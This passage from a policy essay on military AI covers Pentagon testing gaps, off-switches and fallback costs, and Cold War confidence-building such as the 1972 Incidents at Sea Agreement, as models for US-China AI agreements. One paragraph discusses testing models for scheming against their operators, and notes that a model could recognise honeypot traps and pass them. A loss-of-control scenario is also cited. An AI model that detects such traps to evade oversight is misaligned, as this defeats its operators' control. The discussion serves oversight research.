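The four offices that had not identified risks are more worrying than the six that had. Every useful military system carries some operational risk, so an office that has found none has probably not looked hard, although some of the projects were at an early stage. The three that did not know about monitoring matter because a model's performance can change when conditions change. Kane and Chaudhry say that testing a system once and then deploying it for good is an obsolete practice for this kind of AI.

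GAO cautions that ten cases cannot represent the whole department. Even if it had chosen them at random, a result of three in ten would be consistent with anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent of all projects. The survey ran from June to August 2025, before Hegseth's orders to speed up, so it can't show how those orders affected safety. By the respondents' accounts, the department had created oversight bodies faster than it had added safety to its systems' requirements.

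When the Pentagon unveiled the Agent Network, a project to build AI agents for battle management, in June 2026, it promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) argues that such promises need supporting evidence, and examines how much confidence current testing methods can justify. An agent that takes 50 steps, with a choice of three actions at each, has more possible paths than anyone could test.

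### Proposals for repair

GAO recommended that the council have a charter setting out its duties and how often it meets, and that the CDAO deal with its staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed but had done neither by 22 October, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). CDAO officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was being reorganised.

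The department has not always acted on recommendations it agreed with, so GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering it to carry out earlier ones. One of these is to set a timeline for defining and identifying its AI workforce. The department partly agreed, and in August 2024 it sent a plan in which it said it needed more money. By September 2025 it had given GAO no further information. Without knowing how many AI specialists it employs, the department will find it hard to judge how many more testers it needs. In a separate review of how agencies buy AI, defence officials told GAO that they were not prepared to collect lessons learned from purchases because no policy required it. One part of the armed forces may therefore repeat another's mistakes over test requirements or rights to data.

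Others want Congress to go further. Senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote in September 2026 that agencies seemed to have put rapid adoption ahead of effective governance, and Reed has called for clearer limits, as Military Times reports. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress asks for safeguards in the annual defence bill for 2027. Congress could protect a few essential tests by writing them into the bill, because the Barrier Removal Board could not waive a law as it could another memo.

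*Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) suggests what some of those tests might be. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would first check each model during development for signs of scheming against its operators, and check whether their controls would hold if it did scheme. Only models that passed would go on to trials in realistic conditions. These could include traps that give a model an apparent chance to misbehave unseen. A model that recognises the trap will pass it, so a clean result is weaker evidence than a failure.

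Plans for emergencies are at an earlier stage. Egan and colleagues recommend contingency plans for specific AI scenarios, so that officials can act quickly, and regular exercises that include companies. Stix and colleagues want emergency response plans that are broad and easy to carry out. They expect that society will eventually give AI systems enough access and resources to cause a loss of control, and that preparedness will then mean indefinitely preventing anything from triggering it. They also think an ordinary malfunction could be the trigger even if researchers solved alignment. The forecast is debatable, but the practical advice is the same as Danzig's, because a plan for switching off a faulty system is useful whatever caused the fault.

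RAND published a plan for loss-of-control emergencies in 2025. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) finds that this and similar work covers one kind of crisis in depth and leaves out the rest. It argues that governments have plenty of scenarios but seldom turn them into lists of the capabilities they need. Britain's risk register treats AI as a chronic problem, so it does not prompt planning for a sudden crisis. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents with earthquakes and epidemics as matters to monitor and prevent, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). These plans are mostly for civilian authorities. Military systems add a further difficulty because a unit may have to switch off a faulty AI while under attack.

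### Cost, delay and secrecy

An official asked to pay for a fallback mode will want to know how likely the failure is, and Danzig says that nobody can tell. The official can still work out how likely it would have to be. Suppose that a fallback costs C a year and reduces the damage from a failure from D to d. It is worth having if the yearly chance of failure, q, satisfies

q > C/(D − d)

Suppose, in invented units, that a fallback costs 1 a year and that a failure does 500 in damage without it and 100 with it. The fallback is then worth buying if the chance of failure is above 0.25 percent a year. By the rule of three, the military would need about 1,200 years of use without a failure to show that the rate was lower than that. For a new system that could do great damage, uncertainty about the failure rate is therefore a reason to buy the fallback.

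Under the inequality, precautions with serious drawbacks are hard to justify for minor failures. An off switch adds weight, gives the enemy a way to interfere, and is one more part that can fail at the wrong moment. Testing delays deployment, and soldiers may be fighting with something worse in the meantime. A military could reasonably reserve full precautions for systems that fire weapons, choose targets or spread by themselves, and let offices try out programs that draft memos.

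Considering failure from the start also reduces delay. Designers can add a separate firing circuit to a drawing in an afternoon, but adding it to a thousand finished drones means recalling them. Egan and colleagues go further and call risk management a precondition of progress, because a disaster could turn the public against the technology, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did with nuclear power. That may be less true of weapons, since the V-22 Osprey stayed in service despite its crashes. The armed forces therefore can't count on public anger to keep them cautious.

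Keeping an off switch secret makes it harder for enemies to use, but also stops outsiders from finding its faults. Before each programme, IARPA weighed the advantages and disadvantages of making it secret, according to Statecraft's *How to predict the future*. One consideration was whether the best researchers worked in universities, where most people have no security clearance. The same reasoning applies to red teams and accident inquiries. A military can often publish how a system failed, as General Atomics did after its autopilot miscalculated an aircraft's weight, without revealing what the system does in combat.

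### The danger of encouraging recklessness

Better safeguards may lead commanders to take more risks. During the Cold War, critics of civil defence argued that a country with good fallout shelters might be more willing to risk nuclear war. Similarly, a military with a good recovery plan might deploy systems it would otherwise have held back.

Expected harm is the chance of failure multiplied by the damage. If a containment measure halves the damage, expected harm rises only if commanders accept more than twice the chance of failure. If the measure reduces the damage by only 10 percent, an 11 percent rise in the chance of failure cancels the benefit. The worst case is an off switch that nobody has tried under jamming, because it may encourage commanders to take more risk without reducing the damage.

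Planning can also frighten people into caution. In 1983 the Pentagon ran a war game called Proud Prophet, which used actual American war plans. According to the political scientist Paul Bracken, who took part, limited nuclear strikes in the game led to an all-out exchange that killed half a billion people, and officials afterwards dropped some of their more aggressive ideas. Similarly, a commander who has watched a simulated accident with an AI system get out of hand may be slower to approve that system than one who has only seen a sales demonstration.

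People are most likely to be reckless when they are protected from the risks they take and others are not. A fallback that saves a ship's crew does not protect a nearby airliner, so the captain may accept a danger that the passengers would refuse. Officials who approve a weapon should therefore count harm to bystanders separately, and should not treat a recovery plan as reducing the risk until a unit has made it work in an exercise.

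## Cooperating with rivals on shared risks

An armed force can design its own weapons to fail safely, but it does not control a rival's designs, and a rival's accident may harm it. Sometimes the damage crosses the border. After a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government did not warn its neighbours, and Sweden found out two days later when radiation set off alarms at one of its nuclear plants. An accident can also look like an attack. If a software fault makes a Chinese drone boat ram an American destroyer, the destroyer's captain would not know that the collision was an accident. And a fault in a rival's warning system could lead the rival to retaliate for an attack that never happened, as the Soviet alarm that Petrov doubted might have done.

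Danzig therefore wants the United States to help its opponents control their technology, which he considers the most demanding of his recommendations. His summary for CNAS names five instruments. Each would require something different for AI:

- **Reporting systems** tell other governments quickly about an accident. The parties would have to agree on which AI failures count, and keep somebody on duty to send and receive reports. A government also can't report a failure it has not noticed.
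- **Shared controls** are safeguards that both sides adopt, such as a switch that a person must operate before any launch order can go out. Each side would want evidence that the other had really installed it.
- **Common contingency plans** settle what each side will do after an accident. If a program escaped and spread through both countries' networks, engineers might need to exchange samples of it within hours, even though a sample could reveal which flaws it had exploited.
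- **Norms** are shared expectations without legal force. They have to be specific enough for other countries to recognise a breach, which "use AI responsibly" is not.
- **Treaties** bind governments in law. They need definitions that will outlast several generations of software, and usually some way to catch cheats.

Many of these steps are confidence-building measures, which fall short of a treaty but lower the risk that rivals will misread each other. According to an article in Lawfare, these measures have returned to favour because it is politically difficult to agree on treaties and bans, or even to keep the existing ones.

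### The hotline and the duty to report

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to send, decode and translate. In June 1963 their governments agreed to install a direct teleprinter link, which opened that August. They chose text over speech so that each leader would have an exact record and time to think. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship USS Liberty, President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to the ship to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have concluded that the United States was joining the Six-Day War.

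The hotline gave leaders a way to talk but did not oblige them to use it. An agreement of September 1971 requires each side to notify the other at once of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war. The owner of the weapon must also try to make it harmless. The agreement is probably the closest precedent for reporting AI accidents, but a possible nuclear explosion is much easier to define than a serious AI failure.

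Warnings and communication links between rivals help only if the warnings reach the right people and both sides answer calls. In January 1995, Norway launched a research rocket after notifying Russia weeks in advance. The notice never reached the Russian radar crews, who reported a possible missile attack, and President Yeltsin's aides activated the briefcase he would use to order a nuclear response. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

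### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships shadowed each other closely, and some collided. The Soviet Union accepted an American proposal for talks in late 1970. Delegations met in Moscow and then in Washington, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The heads of the two navies, John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, signed an agreement on 25 May 1972.

The agreement regulates how ships and aircraft behave and does not limit how many either side may have. It requires captains to stay clear of each other and forbids simulated attacks on the other side's ships. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it also calls for three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger shipping or aircraft, has the two sides share information about incidents through naval attachés, and requires an annual meeting to review it. A 1973 protocol extends the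 ban on simulated attacks to non-military ships.

Both navies feared that an inexperienced young officer might start a confrontation between the superpowers. The historian David Winkler considers the annual meetings, and the use of attachés instead of diplomats, essential to the agreement's durability, according to a Khabarhub review of his book. Naval officers could discuss a dangerous manoeuvre as a professional problem, and they knew they would have to face each other again the next year.

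The meetings continued when relations were bad. The Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations* (2022) describes the talks of 1981, 1982 and 1983 as cordial, although in 1982 the American defence secretary forbade his delegation to spend a night outside Moscow. In 1983 US Navy Secretary John Lehman said that whenever a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next meeting "and those practices stopped." The Soviet side also complained at the meetings about how American aircraft approached its bombers.

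According to a review published by Air University, Winkler found that incidents became far fewer and less severe after the 1972 agreement. Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, thinks the agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict only mildly. Both may be right, because most collisions at sea would not have started a war. Relations between the superpowers also improved in 1972 for other reasons, so the agreement's effect is hard to isolate.

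The agreement did not stop every incident. Winkler lists more than 300 reportable incidents between the US Navy and the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies since 1972, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Book Review* (2018). The agreement's rules also apply only on the high seas. In early 1988, two American warships sailed through waters off Crimea that the Soviet Union claimed, and Soviet ships rammed both.

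A similar U.S. agreement with China has achieved less. The 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement borrowed many provisions from the 1972 U.S.-Soviet agreement, including annual consultations, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. But in 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft, killing the Chinese pilot, and dangerous encounters have continued since. In 2022 China suspended the talks in protest at an American politician's visit to Taiwan, and it did not resume them until 2024. One likely reason is that the Soviet navy wanted to sail everywhere and so gained from safe passage, whereas China wants American forces to stay away from its coast and so has less interest in making their presence there safe.

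### Sharing the idea of weapon locks

The United States has occasionally told a rival how to make its weapons safer. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the new coded locks on American nuclear weapons in a public speech, and American officials hoped that the Soviet Union would copy them. He explained the idea but not the circuits, so the disclosure did the United States little harm. But there is not much evidence that it soon made Soviet weapons safer. Soviet weapons of that period had no such devices and did not get them until much later, according to *False alarms and incidents* (Podvig, 2025). In the 1990s American officials reportedly turned down Chinese requests for help with similar locks.

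A lock for a bomb is easy to share because it doesn't make the bomb more destructive. Horowitz suggests looking for an equivalent in AI, a technology or practice that improves safety without improving performance, but he admits that nobody yet knows how this would work. The simple switch between a model and its trigger is a reasonable candidate. Better methods of testing a targeting model don't meet this standard, because they also help its developers make it more accurate.

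### An agreement on autonomous incidents

In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre propose extending the 1972 approach to machines. They argue that a warship out of contact with its government is autonomous in much the same way as a drone. Centuries ago, European states faced this problem with privateers, private ships licensed to attack enemy trade, and developed prize law to govern which ships privateers could attack and how they had to treat the crews.

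Horowitz and Scharre's "international autonomous incidents agreement" would set rules for how autonomous ships and aircraft behave near another country's forces. It could also include notice of deployments in disputed areas, talks between military officers, and a hotline for incidents in progress. The agreement would not have to be legally binding. Its main advantage is that other countries can watch what a drone does even though they can't read its code. For example, radar can record a breach of a rule to stay 500 metres away.

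The best rules would be ones that each side has a selfish reason to follow. Soldiers have such a reason not to fake surrender, because an enemy who has been tricked may stop accepting real surrenders. A rule is harder to sustain when following it puts a country's own forces in danger. Under prize law, submarines were supposed to surface before attacking a merchant ship, which left them exposed, and Germany stopped complying during the First World War. Once a war began, countries would probably also abandon a rule that made their drones easy to destroy.

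One of Horowitz and Scharre's suggested rules is that autonomous systems never fire first. If every country programmed its systems this way and announced it, no exchange of fire should begin. But a system can wrongly detect an attack. Suppose that two such ships meet 500 times a year, and that in each meeting each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of mistaking something for incoming fire. The chance of at least one mistaken shot in a year is

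1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5 percent

The other ship then fires back, as the rule permits. The exchange continues even though both ships are following the agreement, so the agreement should also limit how much force a machine can use before a person takes over.

Two further proposals are to mark autonomous vehicles, for instance with lights or radio signals, and to keep them out of certain areas. Horowitz and Scharre point out weaknesses in both. Operators have misunderstood the modes of their own systems, so foreign sailors could easily misread a light. The areas where an incident is most likely to escalate are usually disputed, and a government that keeps its drones out may appear to give up its claim.

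In February 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in China's People's Liberation Army, publicly favoured confidence-building measures with the United States covering military AI, citing the 1972 agreement. American work on the details has been modest. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study the proposal. One participant at the resulting workshop guessed that people had spent more hours on the subject that day than ever before in total. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) applied the approach to uncrewed systems in the Indo-Pacific. No governments have signed such an agreement.

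### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have reached three understandings on military or dangerous AI, all of them brief.

| Date | What they agreed | Public evidence | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | People, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | Both governments' summaries of the meeting | Whether it covers warning systems and the advice leaders receive |
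| September 2026 | A channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents | Official statements | Which incidents count, who staffs it and what follows an alert |
| November 2026 | Humans should be involved in military AI decisions | An interview with the US Treasury Secretary | Which systems and operations it covers, and what involvement means |

The nuclear understanding that Presidents Biden and Xi reached in Peru did not require either country to change anything it was known to be doing, which probably made it easier to accept. In their CNAS paper, Horowitz and Scharre had argued that the consequences of cheating on such a promise are small, because states will sign it only if it already matches their practice. For the same reason, the promise may do little to restrain a government until it is tempted to automate. A country that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack may be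 strongly tempted to do so. Automatic retaliation could even reassure such a country enough to wait out an ambiguous warning, so banning it carries some risk.

Trump and Xi agreed on the incident channel in Washington in September 2026. The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He offered no assurance that rules would follow, and in September Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails that might cause America to lose its lead.

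A week after that speech, officials still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The threshold for sending an alert may be the hardest part to settle. If it is too high, the damage may spread before the first alert, but a threshold that is too low would require each side to tell the other about faults in its most secret systems, which both would probably stop doing.

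Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent described their agreement on military AI to CNBC in two different ways. The Straits Times quotes him as saying that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that the technology makes, and also that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version covers every decision about a target, while the second covers only the launch of a major operation, which no military is likely to leave to software. Even under the first, it is unclear whether a person who approves a long list of targets without checking them is "involved".

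Beijing's public account is more general. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That sentence does not mention military decisions. China's summary of the meeting also records a plan to work on "strategic stability", according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, which appeared before the White House had published its own summary. By 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

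Vague understandings can still be useful. The hotline took a few months to negotiate, but the Incidents at Sea Agreement took more than a year to prepare and depended on officers who knew exactly which manoeuvres frightened them. At their next meeting, expected in Miami in December according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the presidents could ask military officers to start similar work on AI. An approaching summit also sped up the 1972 talks.

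### The Political Declaration and the UN talks

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in February 2023. About sixty countries have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. Endorsing states say they will test military AI throughout its life, train its users to understand its limits, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding and has no inspectors. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version countries endorsed in November 2023 left this out.

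The declaration is most useful as a checklist for allies that are just starting to buy military AI. It has less influence over rivals who never accepted it. American practice may weaken that influence further, because the United States promises thorough testing while its defence secretary treats testing as a "blocker", which gives other governments an excuse to ignore the promise.

Since 2017 a group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva, under a treaty on inhumane conventional weapons. The group works by consensus, so any country can block an agreement. In December 2024, 166 countries voted in the General Assembly for more talks in New York, while Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. In 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for a binding treaty by 2026. In November 2026 he still called autonomous weapons politically unacceptable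 and demanded a ban, according to Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026).

Much of the difficulty in agreeing on limits for autonomous weapons has come from defining them. In 2018 China supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but its proposed definition covered only weapons that nobody could stop once they had started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would have affected almost nothing. A broad definition, however, could include air-defence systems that many countries already rely on to protect their ships.

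### Checking what software does

Inspectors can count missile silos, but a drone that a person steers looks the same as one that steers itself. Even if a government let inspectors read the code, it could install a different version soon after they left. With a trained model, inspectors would learn little even from the code and the weights.

Rules about behaviour avoid part of this problem, but only when others can see the behaviour. A drone that keeps its distance for years in peacetime may have a second mode for war. If a rival's drones keep their distance in all 300 observed encounters, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 percent on how often they would fail to do so in similar encounters. That bound doesn't apply to a crisis, when their owner might switch modes. Decision-support software is harder still to check, because foreign observers can see a strike but not the recommendation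 behind it.

Verification matters less when cheating brings little advantage. A government that secretly lets its drones sail closer than the agreed distance gains a small advantage and may be caught, but secretly building an AI that can find hidden missile submarines could give it a decisive one. Governments can therefore agree on rules for encounters and on reporting accidents well before they can agree to limit capabilities.

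### Helping a rival too much

Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that if the United States teaches other armed forces to test AI properly, an adversary's weapons may become more effective. A rough inequality shows when this is worth the risk. Let A be the yearly accident harm that the shared knowledge prevents in the rival's forces, and s the share of that harm that would have fallen on the country doing the sharing. Let w be the yearly chance of war between them, and E the extra harm that the rival's better weapons would do in one. Sharing pays if

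s·A > w·E

Suppose that A is 40, s is a quarter, w is 2 percent and E is 300, which are all invented values. Sharing then prevents 10 units of harm a year and adds 6. If the chance of war rises to 4 percent, sharing adds 12 units and is no longer worthwhile. By this reasoning, governments should share knowledge most freely when it concerns accidents that spread, such as runaway computer viruses, or that could start a nuclear war. They should be more careful with methods that mainly help a missile find its target.

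Information may also flow in only one direction. The United States publishes audits of its military AI programmes, including their failures, while China publishes little comparable material. American officials who expect nothing in return will be reluctant to disclose more. It would help if both countries exchanged the same kind of document on the same day and kept the exchange confidential. The 1998 agreement with China keeps the details of consultations private, and officers are probably more candid about mistakes that will not be made public.

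In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams that learn how capable their rivals are can become more reckless. Sharing information about off switches, accident procedures and past mishaps does not reveal who is ahead, so it should carry less of this risk than sharing performance figures.

Sharing AI safety techniques with a rival could backfire if the rival takes more risks because its AI is safer. Stafford and colleagues' model suggests that this is less likely between bitter rivals than between mild competitors. If that applies to the United States and China, their hostility makes sharing less likely to backfire, though it also makes sharing politically difficult.

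### The part researchers could play

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that the people who build AI should take a leading part in designing limits on its military use. Horowitz and Scharre had suggested a smaller role, in which civilian scientists from rival countries study AI safety together. They based the idea on the 1975 Apollo–Soyuz mission, when American and Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit. American and Chinese experts already meet unofficially, and Horowitz thinks these meetings improve understanding and could lead to further cooperation.

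Joint research is easier to start than drafting an agreement because neither government has to give anything up, but it can go on for years without affecting any weapons. Researchers who help to draft an agreement can influence weapons directly, but they would need to know how armed forces use AI, and much of that is secret. Many of them also work for companies that sell AI to one of the parties. The workshop that Founders Pledge funded brought together company experts, officials, military officers and scholars, which seems better than leaving the design of an agreement to any one of those groups.

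In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out how to detect secret nuclear tests. They agreed on a network of monitoring stations, but governments later disagreed about whether it could distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, and about how many inspections they would need to settle doubtful cases. The 1963 treaty therefore banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where detection was easier, and left underground tests legal. Researchers working on military AI could likewise start with what is easier to detect, the movements of ships and aircraft that radar can record, while they look for a way to inspect what runs in a data centre.
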